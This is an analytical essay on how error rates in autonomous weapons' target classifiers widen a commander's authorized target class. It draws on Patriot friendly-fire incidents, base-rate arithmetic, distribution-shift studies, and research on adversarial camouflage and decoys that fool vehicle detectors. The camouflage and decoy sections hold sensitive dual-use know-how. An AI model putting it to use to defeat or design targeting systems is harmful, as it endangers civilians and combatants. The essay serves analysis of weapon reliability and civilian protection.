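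The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of friendly air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them more practice on generic threats than on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board also faulted the rules of engagement, flight routes planned without regard to the Patriots' positions, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

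American and British officials emphasized different causes. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). A British minister's written statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004) listed the transponder too, but also the broad criteria for classifying missiles and the weak rules of engagement. The British explanation is more useful for designing a target-class limit because transponders will sometimes fail, and the breadth of the criteria determines how many aircraft with failed transponders the computer labels as missiles.

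After the Tornado shootdown, the Army added a human check, but it also failed. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look, while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a track that matched "ballistic missile" when no missile was there. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at a qualifying track, so one of them launched a missile. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

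### How far the good record reaches

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two friendly aircraft shot down amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. Hawley counts engagements instead, and two of the 11 hit friendly aircraft. Eleven cases are too few to establish a rate, but this measure is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears on the screen, because it leaves out the flights that raised no alarm.

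Other weapons that fire on a class of target have cleaner records. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) summarizes a meeting of government and independent experts. One speaker said that C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases, had produced no reported "collateral-damage" incidents in 11 years. Another knew of no reported civilian casualties from Trophy, which protects armored vehicles by firing metal balls at incoming munitions and had then been in use for five years. A speaker rated Israel's Iron Dome almost 90 percent effective at interception but said it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as possible threats.

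There is less public evidence about the Harpy. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) advertises more than 40 years of field experience and "unmatched mission success in combat," but doesn't say how many targets the weapon has hit or what they were. A lack of reported errors is also weaker evidence of accuracy for a loitering munition than for a base's guns. People at the base will usually notice if the guns hit the wrong thing, but the attackers may have no one at the site to check what a munition hit 200 miles away.

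The good records are also due in large part to where and how armed forces used the weapons. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, explains why early air-defense guns such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx raised fewer concerns than newer weapons. The guns stayed in a fixed position, so users knew roughly where they would fire. Users were beside the guns and could turn them off when conditions changed. The target profile was simple, a projectile in the sky, and users could work out what might set the weapon off.

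According to the ICRC's summary, C-RAM's computer also constantly received the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and used them to calculate zones in which the gun could fire. Its rounds self-destructed if they missed, the commander could stop it at any time, and units switched it on only for limited periods. Like the drone's area limit, the flight data protects an airliner even if the gun's own radar would have misread it.

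Navies have relied on similar limits. The ICRC's summary describes the MU90, a torpedo that hunts submarines after launch without further human control and does not operate above a set depth. The depth limit keeps it away from surface ships, regardless of how its sonar classifies their sound. Some participants thought autonomy was easier at sea because there are fewer other objects there than on land, but others replied that civilian equipment was making the sea more crowded.

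In 2003, the Patriot missile system met several of these conditions. It was stationary during operations, a crew sat at its controls, and its targets were missiles in flight. It still shot down two friendly aircraft, which suggests that an absence of civilians is too narrow a test. Friendly aircraft, like civilian ones, lower the base rate of real targets among the objects a system detects. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It thought that a largely automatic system, built for heavy missile attacks and run by crews trained to trust it, was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

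The board's recommendation to give operators more control is reasonable, but operators also need good information. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, having mistaken it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement (New Lines Magazine, *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*). The aircraft had been flying from a carrier in the same force. The Navy's investigation called the incident entirely avoidable and found that the ship's captain had little awareness of the situation (Marine Corps Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

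A drone that searches roads for armored vehicles would lack most of the protections that C-RAM had. It moves away from its user, it may have no radio link for stopping it, and nobody gives it the routes of farmers and delivery drivers. Its target profile is a learned visual pattern rather than the path of a mortar round. C-RAM's clean eleven-year record against mortar rounds is therefore little evidence about such a drone. A commander would need to know how often its matches are wrong on roads like the ones it will search.

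## How classification errors widen the limit

Suppose the two-hour mission covers an area with 20 armored vehicles and 2,000 others, mostly cars, vans, trucks and tractors. The drone's classifier finds 90 percent of the armored vehicles and mislabels 1 percent of the others as armored. These figures are illustrative. The classifier will label 38 vehicles as armored, 18 correctly and 20 wrongly, so 47 percent of them are in the authorized class.

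The commander permitted attacks on 20 vehicles, but the drone treats 38 as targets, even though its classifier is right about 99 percent of unarmored vehicles. The commander would have ruled out more than half of those 38. If the drone carries one warhead and dives at its first match, it is slightly more likely to hit a van or a tractor than an armored vehicle.

### The share of matches that are correct

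Let t be the share of armored vehicles that the classifier finds, f the share of other vehicles that it mislabels as armored, and b the base rate. Then:

share of matches that are correct = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

Statisticians call this share precision. In the example, t is 0.9, f is 0.01, and b is 20 in 2,020, or just under 1 percent.

The odds form of the same formula is easier to do in one's head:

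correct matches / wrong matches = (t / f) × (armored vehicles / other vehicles)

Here the odds that a match is correct are 90 × 1/100, or nine correct matches for every ten wrong ones. The 90 depends mainly on the classifier, and the 1/100 mainly on the place. A match from this classifier is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by 90, but wrong matches still outnumber correct ones because the odds started at 1 to 100.

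| Case | Armored vehicles found | Others mislabeled | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% of 20 | 1% of 2,000 | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Smaller area, fewer other vehicles | 90% of 20 | 1% of 200 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Most armored vehicles have left | 90% of 5 | 1% of 2,000 | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| Stricter threshold | 70% of 20 | 0.1% of 2,000 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
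| Higher error rate after distribution shift | 90% of 20 | 3% of 2,000 | 18 | 60 | 23% |

A commander who can draw the boundary around the armored vehicles and leave out most of the traffic reduces the share of wrong matches as much as a far better classifier would. But this works only while the intelligence on the vehicles' location is accurate. If 15 of the 20 armored vehicles drive off before the drone arrives, more than four in five of its matches will be wrong. A successful attack has the same effect, because each armored vehicle destroyed lowers the base rate for the next drone.

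Under the same written permission, the stricter threshold rules out 18 vehicles that aren't armored, but it also misses four more armored vehicles. Those four matter little for a drone with one warhead, since 14 possible targets serve nearly as well as 18. They matter more when every missed tank can go on to shoot at someone.

Even the strict setting may be too loose for some commanders. If they want 95 percent of matches to be correct, a classifier that still finds 90 percent of the armored vehicles can mislabel only about one of the 2,000 others.

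The last row shows the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. Snow, a new camera angle or an unfamiliar kind of farm has changed the classifier's scores, while the threshold has stayed the same. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies in which researchers tuned thresholds on images like the training images and then kept them for changed conditions. Neither approach guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions. In one of the studies, the detector's errors were mostly missed objects, so a shift need not triple the false positives as it does in the table. It can instead leave the drone with fewer matches of every kind. The commander doesn't know beforehand which way the rates will move.

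### Repeated looks and the highest score

A circling drone sees the same vehicle many times. Suppose its software accepts a vehicle as a target as soon as one look passes the threshold. If the errors in different looks are independent, the chance that an unarmored vehicle is not mislabeled in any of five looks is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 percent, so the error rate per vehicle rises from 1 percent to 4.9 percent. The drone now finds nearly all 20 armored vehicles, but it also accepts 98 of the 2,000 other vehicles as targets, so only 17 percent of the vehicles it accepts are armored.

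The software could instead require at least three of the five looks to classify a vehicle as armored. If the errors were independent, this would solve most of the problem without improving the classifier. An unarmored vehicle would pass the test about one time in 100,000, and the drone would still find 99 percent of the armored ones.

In practice, a classifier's repeated looks at the same object are not independent. If a tractor's front loader resembles a gun turret in one frame, it will probably resemble one in the next. Test-set builders allow for this. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, kept only every tenth frame of one set of drone footage because neighboring frames differed so little. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, chose not to split radar images randomly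 between training and testing, because views of a vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates and would appear in both sets.

If all five looks always gave the same answer, the error rate would stay at 1 percent under either rule. In practice the rate will lie somewhere between the extremes, and engineers can find out where only by counting errors per vehicle, rather than per image, over whole passes with the drone's own firing rule in place.

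A drone with 38 matches and one warhead might also choose the match with the highest score. If the scores of armored and unarmored vehicles followed two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the error rates in the example, that match would nearly always be an armored vehicle.

However, a high score can come from a real resemblance to the class or from an error, and with 2,000 unarmored vehicles, a large error has many chances to occur. The unarmored vehicles that reach the top of the list are the ones with the largest errors. Suppose the 18 armored vehicles score between 0.80 and 0.95, while four livestock trailers with slatted sides score 0.99 because of some quirk in the training images. Four drones that attack the four highest-scoring matches will hit the four trailers, even though almost half of all the matches are correct. If an area contains no armored vehicles, the best match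 is wrong however high its score.

### Objects of a kind the classifier never learned

A 1 percent error rate applies only to the kinds of vehicle in the test, so it gives no assurance about a kind that was missing from both the training and the test images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that traditional classifiers have to assign even such an object to one of the classes they were trained on.

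A threshold may not help because of how the scores are calculated. Many classifiers first compute a raw number for each label, then convert these numbers into scores with a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. Suppose a classifier gives a tank raw numbers of 8 for "armored vehicle", 5 for "truck" and 4 for "car". The tank's score for "armored vehicle" is then 0.94. Suppose the same classifier gives a combine harvester, which was not in its training data, 1, −2 and −3. All three numbers are low, as they should be for something that fits none of the labels. But softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers, which are the same as for the tank, so the harvester also scores 0.94 for "armored vehicle".

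*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) points out that a classifier's confidence score ranks the available labels against each other and does not establish that any of them fits. In its figures, which are for birds rather than vehicles, one classifier accepted 16 percent of the birds from unfamiliar species as members of a species it knew. Of the unfamiliar birds to which it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, it accepted 44 percent. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes how classifiers give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown objects that resemble a known class. For a drone looking for armored vehicles, those would be the large, boxy or tracked machines on farms and building sites.

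Shaya found a similar effect in radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network was trained on images of 30 types from both a lower and a higher angle, and of the other ten from only the lower angle. It was then tested on images of those ten from the higher angle. When the two angles were furthest apart, the network labeled 89.5 percent of these images as one of the 30 types, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing, and named only 9 percent correctly. It named 22 percent correctly when none of the 40 types had training images from the higher angle, so adding those images for 30 types made it worse at recognizing the other ten. The network was right about the 30 types 69 percent of the time, and a user who checked only those would have had little reason to suspect that it did so badly on the others.

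A single feature can push an unusual object toward a military label. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a ship classifier that gave a whaling ship a suspiciously high military score. A map of the pixels that influenced the score highlighted the harpoon. The scores for all the labels were low, with the leading one at 28 percent, so a threshold would have stopped an attack. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) reports networks that mistook a fire truck and a truck with a red cab for military vehicles. It suggests that training pictures of guns and tanks firing, with bright red flames, had linked the color to the military class. The dataset was small, and the explanation is a guess, but people are unlikely to look for this kind of error because they would not make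 it themselves.

### Scores that overstate confidence

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match its success rate, and training for accuracy doesn't ensure this. In an example in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), an image network's scores were too close to 0 and 1 and had to be corrected toward the middle. Such a correction relies on labeled examples from conditions like those the classifier will be used in. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, notes that calibration is often lost when conditions change and is hard to restore without labels from the new conditions.

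A change in the base rate alone can invalidate the calibration, even if every vehicle looks as it did in the test. Suppose the developers test the example's classifier on 100 armored vehicles and 100 others. It makes 90 correct matches and one wrong one, so they report that 99 percent of its matches are correct. With the same two error rates, only 47 percent of its matches are correct over the 2,020 vehicles in the commander's area, but a commander who has heard only the 99 percent figure will expect almost no mistakes.

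In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force gave a well-known example of misplaced confidence. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental recognition program received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and said the program was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time. The 90 percent was the program's confidence in its answers, though people sometimes retell the story as a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 25 percent.

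Simpson blamed the training data and did not want the Air Force to give up on such software. The account is also weak evidence because it omits the number of images used in the test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the account which change made the software perform worse. Later experiments have varied such conditions separately.

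### Radar tests, from MSTAR to new scenes

For more than 25 years, researchers have measured vehicle recognition in radar images mainly with MSTAR, a dataset that the US military released in the 1990s. Its images come from synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground with radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. In the standard test, a neural network must identify ten types of vehicle, including tanks and troop carriers but also a bulldozer and a truck. Current networks identify about 99 percent correctly.

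The test is easier than it sounds. The training images were taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and the test images at 15. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a version with a single serial-numbered vehicle for each type, so a network is trained and tested on the same individual vehicle. Most of the public images also come from one grassy site.

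Shaya measured how much the vehicle itself contributes to classification accuracy on the MSTAR images. A modern network classified 99.1 percent of the full images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the central square of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still classified 73.3 percent of the images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing, because the ground differed between vehicle types and the network had learned those differences. Radar specialists had warned of this effect in MSTAR as early as 2004.

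Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, set out to replace MSTAR with drone images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The best of ten methods identified 96.4 percent of vehicles correctly when the training and test images came from the same mix of scenes. When the researchers trained the methods on sandstone and bare-soil scenes and tested them on city, factory and woodland scenes, accuracy fell to between 12.9 and 33.6 percent.

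Shaya repeated the scene change to find the reason. The network was right 96.8 percent of the time on fresh images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent of the time in the new ones. With everything but the vehicle blanked out, a version of the network was right 30.8 percent of the time in the new scenes. The background had improved accuracy in the training scenes but reduced it in new ones. A second network, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more when the test scenes matched the training scenes, and it did not solve the problem of new scenes.

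Accuracy also falls as the viewing angle moves away from those in the training data. Shaya held the amount of training data fixed and found an average accuracy of 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. A drone that circles at a shallow angle and then dives steeply can change its viewing angle by that much in one attack. Other changes reduced accuracy much less. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different radar frequency band, the best method was still 89 percent accurate.

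None of these percentages can be used directly as the error rate in the formula, because the networks had to tell 40 civilian types apart, and confusing two models of van would not affect a limit to armored vehicles. The tests are evidence that an accuracy figure from one set of places may be nearly worthless in another. A drone's error rate could change as sharply between two districts, but the size of that change can't be estimated from these data.

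### Thermal and visible-light tests

Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organization TNO, found a similar drop with thermal images from drones. They trained a detector to find vehicles of any kind and measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and outlines vehicles more accurately. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the three datasets it had trained on, 50.8 on another dataset with similar views, and 25.6 on one that a drone had filmed from a much lower altitude.

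Training on data from the new surroundings recovered much of the lost performance. When the researchers added real thermal images from the two unfamiliar datasets, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. They also used software to turn ordinary color photographs of the new surroundings into artificial thermal images, which at best brought the scores to 62.4 and 41.6. These results are more encouraging for an armed force that already has plenty of drone video from a front line than for one that has to prepare for a place it hasn't yet filmed.

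In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on footage from military sites in France and Norway. The footage was unpublished, so no detector could have trained on it. The best detector reached an average precision of about 29 percent. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the measure. Some of the errors that lowered the scores were harmless, such as outlining a tank without its gun barrel. The researchers conclude that military recognition systems still need training on military images. A free detector installed on a drone without such training is likely to perform poorly.

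Conditions can also vary a lot within one war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave a general-purpose image model 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It correctly identified the kind of vehicle in 81 percent of the pictures from one video, 88 percent from another and 45 percent from the third. An average over all three would not have shown how poorly the model did on the third.

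Training a classifier on military images can greatly improve its accuracy on clear images while barely improving it in snow. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a general model on 18 types of military vehicle under simulated rain, snow and other obstructions. Training only the model's output layer on these types raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. But the share of that accuracy it kept in snow, averaged over every density from none to total, fell from 54 to 36 percent. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. A buyer who saw only the results on clear images would therefore overestimate how much the training had helped in snow.

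In one family of models that van Woerden and colleagues tested, the largest correctly classified 88.5 percent of the clear pictures, compared with 70.5 percent for the smallest. The largest also kept more of its accuracy when rain or other obstructions covered the vehicle. Drones that can carry more computing power should therefore make fewer errors than these figures suggest.

These tests don't report the figure a commander most needs, which is the share of ordinary vehicles that the software would classify as armored. Eker et al. and Liezenga et al. merged all vehicles into one class, the new radar dataset contains no military vehicles, and the test in simulated snow contains no civilian ones.

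### What a clean test can prove

Suppose engineers measure how often the classifier mislabels unarmored vehicles by showing it 300 of them, and it makes no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, the chance of no errors in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and any higher rate would make that result less likely. The engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no more than about 1 percent.

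If n trials produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n. To get the bound down to 0.1 percent, the engineers need about 3,000 trials without an error. One error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

In the commander's area, an error rate of 1 percent was enough to make most matches wrong. So even if the weapon made no errors in 300 trials, the engineers could not rule out that it would hit more unarmored vehicles than armored ones there. If the weapon found nine in ten armored vehicles, they would need about 6,300 trials without an error to establish that 95 percent of its matches would be correct.

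All of this assumes that the trials are representative, meaning that each is a random draw from the vehicles, backgrounds, angles and weather that the drone will meet on its mission. If they are not, running more of the same trials does not help. Shaya's network was tested on close to 2,000 held-out images from its training scenes, enough by the usual formula to estimate its accuracy there at 96.8 percent, give or take a percentage point. In the new scenes its accuracy was 22.8 percent.

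The draws must also be independent. Three thousand frames of the same ten tractors are much closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

Engineers usually test a weapon before anyone knows where it will fight, so they can't sample the roads where it will be used. Even a representative test goes out of date. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, note that the surroundings become less like the training data as a conflict goes on. Crews weld cages onto their tanks, civilians leave or come back, and an opponent may deliberately change how vehicles look. An armed force could get a more representative sample by flying the drone without a warhead over the area itself and having people check its matches. This takes time and requires access to the area before the attack.

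The test also has to include objects outside the class, a point Moyes made about the heat-seeking weapon that found every armored vehicle in a row. A test on armored vehicles alone measures t but not f, so software that labeled every object "armored vehicle" would get a perfect score.

Choosing those outside objects is difficult because there is no complete list of what might be on a road. Alblas and colleagues note that nobody can test every possible image, so testers have to look for patterns in the failures they find. The researchers tried to speed up this search with software that groups test pictures by their surroundings and describes each group in words. In a test on photographs of dogs, the software found faults that the researchers had added deliberately. When they tried it on military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and they don't think the method is ready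 to replace human testers.

Error rates are hardest to bound for rare objects. If combine harvesters make up 1 percent of the vehicles in an error-free test of 3,000, the test includes 30 of them, which is enough to bound the classifier's error rate on harvesters at only about 10 percent. Yet for a few weeks each summer, harvesters may be among the most common large vehicles on the roads the drone is searching.

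## Camouflage and decoys that change what the classifier reports

The errors described so far are accidents caused by snow, an unfamiliar farm or a machine missing from the training images. An opponent can also cause errors on purpose, by making tanks harder to recognize or by putting out decoys that the classifier will label as tanks. Both methods change what the drone will attack, even though the commander's authorization stays the same.

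### Concealment and imitation

In the area with 20 armored vehicles and 2,000 others, the classifier made 18 correct matches and 20 wrong ones. Suppose the tank crews add camouflage that cuts the share of armored vehicles the classifier finds from 90 percent to 30 percent. It then makes only 6 correct matches but the same 20 wrong ones, because the vans and tractors have not changed. The share of matches that fall within the authorization drops from 47 to 23 percent.

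With the camouflage, a drone that dives at its first match hits the wrong vehicle more than three times in four. A commander who saw only that the number of matches had fallen from 38 to 26 might think the drone had become more selective. If the commander keeps sending drones until they have destroyed six armored vehicles, they will also hit about seven other vehicles without the camouflage and about 20 with it.

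Decoys instead cause the classifier to accept objects that are not tanks. Suppose the opponent leaves its tanks as they are and sets out 30 dummy tanks, and the classifier accepts 27 of them.

| Case | Armored vehicles matched | Civilian vehicles matched | Decoys matched | Share correct | Civilian vehicles matched per armored vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 18 | 20 | 0 | 47% | 1.1 |
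| Camouflage on the tanks | 6 | 20 | 0 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 30 decoys | 18 | 20 | 27 | 28% | 1.1 |
| Both | 6 | 20 | 27 | 11% | 3.3 |

The decoys lower the share of correct matches almost as much as the camouflage does, but they mainly waste the commander's warheads. The drones still hit the same number of civilian vehicles for each tank they hit, and each drone is less likely than before to hit a civilian vehicle. This holds only if the decoys stand in empty fields, because a dummy tank beside a farmhouse draws the warhead to the farmhouse.

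An opponent can also make the classifier label real civilian objects as targets. Researchers have designed coatings that make recognition software report a chosen wrong label, and such a coating could turn a civilian van into a decoy with its driver still inside. In most published experiments on vehicles, researchers have tried to hide the vehicle instead.

Camouflage can endanger more civilian vehicles if drones keep missing tanks, because the classifier's designers may respond by lowering its threshold. Suppose there are 20 camouflaged tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, and the new setting finds 60 percent of the tanks but mislabels 3 percent of the other vehicles as tanks. The classifier then reports 12 correct matches and 60 wrong ones, so only 17 percent are correct, although the authorization still permits attacks only on armored vehicles.

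### What the camouflage experiments measured

Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern designed to make a classifier miss or mislabel an object, though a person may still see the object clearly. In *CAMOU*, Zhang et al. (2019) used a simulator to find patterns that hid vehicles from detectors, which are programs that locate and label objects in a picture. They reported success in many test cases, including with vehicles and detectors they had not used to design the patterns. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls this the first physical adversarial camouflage for vehicles and notes its importance for military applications.

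Later researchers have achieved much larger effects in simulation. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, designed a pattern for one model of electric Audi against one detector, YOLOv3, and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The detector's average precision, which reflects false alarms as well as missed vehicles, fell from 90 to 2 out of 100. On five detectors that had played no part in the design, the plain car scored between 90 and 98 and the camouflaged car between 6 and 28. (Average precision is not the share of vehicles found, so nobody can put these scores straight into the formula for correct matches.)

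The pattern worked least well at ground level, where the camera could see the unpatterned tires. The score was 13 there and zero from 15 degrees up, which is a problem for a drone that looks down on its targets. But the simulated camera was never more than 15 meters from the car, much closer than a drone would normally be when it starts searching.

In *R-PGA*, which shares three authors with the previous paper, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a camouflage pattern both in simulation and on a physical model. In simulation, the pattern cut the average score over six detectors from 61 to 7. They then printed it on stickers, covered a 1:24 scale toy Audi with them, and took about 1,200 photographs from 20 to 50 centimeters away. In those photographs, the score of the detector they had designed the pattern against fell from 91 to 28.

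They also tried the earlier pattern on the toy car. With it, the score averaged 56 and was 82 in dim light, compared with 2 in its designers' simulation. Part of that gap may be because the toy was a different model of Audi. Even so, someone who had read only the first paper would have expected the pattern to work far better than it did.

In simulation, camouflage lowered the scores of two large general-purpose models much less than those of older detectors. GLIP's score fell from 94 to 67, and DINO's from 90 to 74. These are still real losses, but a drone that could carry such a model would find many more of the camouflaged vehicles than one with an older detector.

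An opponent often won't know which classifier a weapon uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that camouflage often loses its effect abruptly on detectors of unknown design. To address this, they designed one pattern against several detectors at once. They report that it worked better than earlier patterns on detectors they had not used in the design, both in simulation and in real-world tests.

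For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), Fang, Gong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory digitally repainted vehicles in real photographs with colors that suited the surroundings. The camouflage reduced average precision by at least 47 points on detectors that had not been used to design it. In aerial photographs of New Zealand, it reduced multimodal language models' accuracy in detecting whether a picture contained a vehicle from 96 percent to about 11 percent.

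That result looks worse for large models than the one for GLIP and DINO, but the test was easier for the camouflage because Fang and colleagues could edit each photograph separately, while a real vehicle's single coat of paint has to work from every side. They acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint. In their physical test, they projected the edited images onto small 3D-printed models, which did lower the detector's confidence.

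Changes of viewpoint matter a great deal. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) put three published patterns, including CAMOU's, and one of their own on the same simulated car. With a fixed camera above the car, two of the four patterns reduced the DETR detector's score to zero in all nine weather and lighting conditions. CAMOU's pattern had no effect at noon or in fog.

None of the four designed patterns hid the car throughout when the camera moved. As the camera flew over, the plain car scored 89 and the camouflaged versions scored between 55 and 82. A random pattern scored 64, hiding the car better than three of the four designs. At night and in heavy rain, seen from the fixed camera, the random pattern also hid the car almost completely. Some of the success that researchers credit to a design may therefore come from covering the car in anything unusual.

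This is the strongest evidence against taking the near-zero scores at face value, but Phute and colleagues also worked only in simulation. The three published patterns had been designed against other detectors, so they may have performed poorly partly because such patterns usually work less well on a detector they weren't designed for.

For a circling drone, the effect of changing views depends on its firing rule. Suppose each of five looks has a 30 percent chance of matching a camouflaged tank, and the looks err independently. A drone that needs only one match will find 83 percent of these tanks, but it will also accept the 98 unarmored vehicles counted earlier as targets. If it needs three matches, it will find only 16 percent of the tanks and accept almost none of the other vehicles. Under the stricter rule, camouflage therefore leads the drone to miss tanks rather than destroy vans. Real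 looks at the same object tend to repeat their errors, so a real drone will benefit less from this rule.

All these experiments used cars or other civilian vehicles and publicly available detectors. None involved a full-size military vehicle, a fielded weapon or several kinds of sensor at once. They also used visible light, while the drone in the example has an infrared camera, which may not register a painted pattern. Infrared detection can be fooled too, since researchers have made clothing that hides people from thermal detectors. The experiments show that a classifier can fail badly on a vehicle that a person would recognize immediately, and that an opponent doesn't always need a copy of the classifier to make it fail.

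### Decoys and disguises in war

Most of the wartime evidence on camouflage and decoys is still about deceiving human observers. During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces hid their tanks and set out decoys. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes this from the cockpit of an A-10 attack aircraft during 28 combat missions. The pilots stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire, searched largely by eye and with binoculars, and saw more decoys as the war went on.

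The number of attacks that hit decoys is still disputed. US military leaders first claimed half of about 300 Serbian tanks. NATO's commander cut the figure to 110 and later to 93 hit, including 26 total losses. The Serbian commander admitted to 13. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces a similarly low count in the American press to a leaked working draft by part of the US assessment team. *Nine Myths About Kosovo*, in the same magazine, rejects the claim that pilots mostly hit decoys.

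Wrecks could not settle the matter, because the Serbian army had time to tow many damaged vehicles away. In 2010 Haun returned to six of the places he had attacked. Villagers' accounts agreed with his mission reports where he had seen the target itself. They disagreed in the one case where he had inferred the target from mud tracks leading from freshly dug earth shelters to a large metal barn. Six sites are too few to say much about the whole campaign, and Haun chose ones near main roads, away from areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

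Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used decoys, Ukraine more than Russia. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Here too, the copies deceived people, who saw them on drone video and passed on their locations.

The best-known case that may involve recognition software is the tires on Russian bombers. Satellite photographs from August 2023 show car tires laid across the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base, and others show outlines of the same aircraft painted on the ground nearby. The reason for the tires is less certain. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's heat image and so interfere with missiles that compare a sensor image with a stored picture. Ukraine was then modifying its Neptune missile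 to attack land targets, reportedly with a heat-imaging seeker.

A year later, the same outlet's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* announced that the US military had confirmed this. It quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that with tires on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." Her claim about the software is credible, but it doesn't confirm Russia's intentions. Neither article describes a missile that missed a bomber because of tires. Confusing a seeker remains the most likely explanation, though some observers have suggested that the tires were meant as simple protection against small drones.

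A cheap transmitter can deceive a weapon that hunts radars by copying the radio pulses stored in the weapon's library, because matching pulses are all that its target profile requires. The US Air Force has bought decoy transmitters of this kind to draw missiles away from its own ground radars. If an opponent put one on the roof of an apartment block, the weapon would classify the block as a "radar emitter".

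A crew can conceal a radar simply by switching it off, as Serbian air-defense crews did for long periods in 1999. Many of their launchers survived the war. But a radar that is off can't guide missiles, so the threat of attack alone gave NATO's aircraft some protection. A tank under a net is also less useful, though it can drive out within a minute or two.

### When the opponent knows the limit

An opponent who knows the target class can use vehicles outside it instead of deceiving the classifier. In 1999, NATO's rules put civilian vehicles off limits. Haun watched Serbian troops take cars from Kosovar Albanians and drive them from village to village, expelling the inhabitants, while much of the armor stayed hidden. He argues that the long dispute over the tank count missed the point, because the air attacks had pushed the Serbs out of their tanks without stopping the expulsions.

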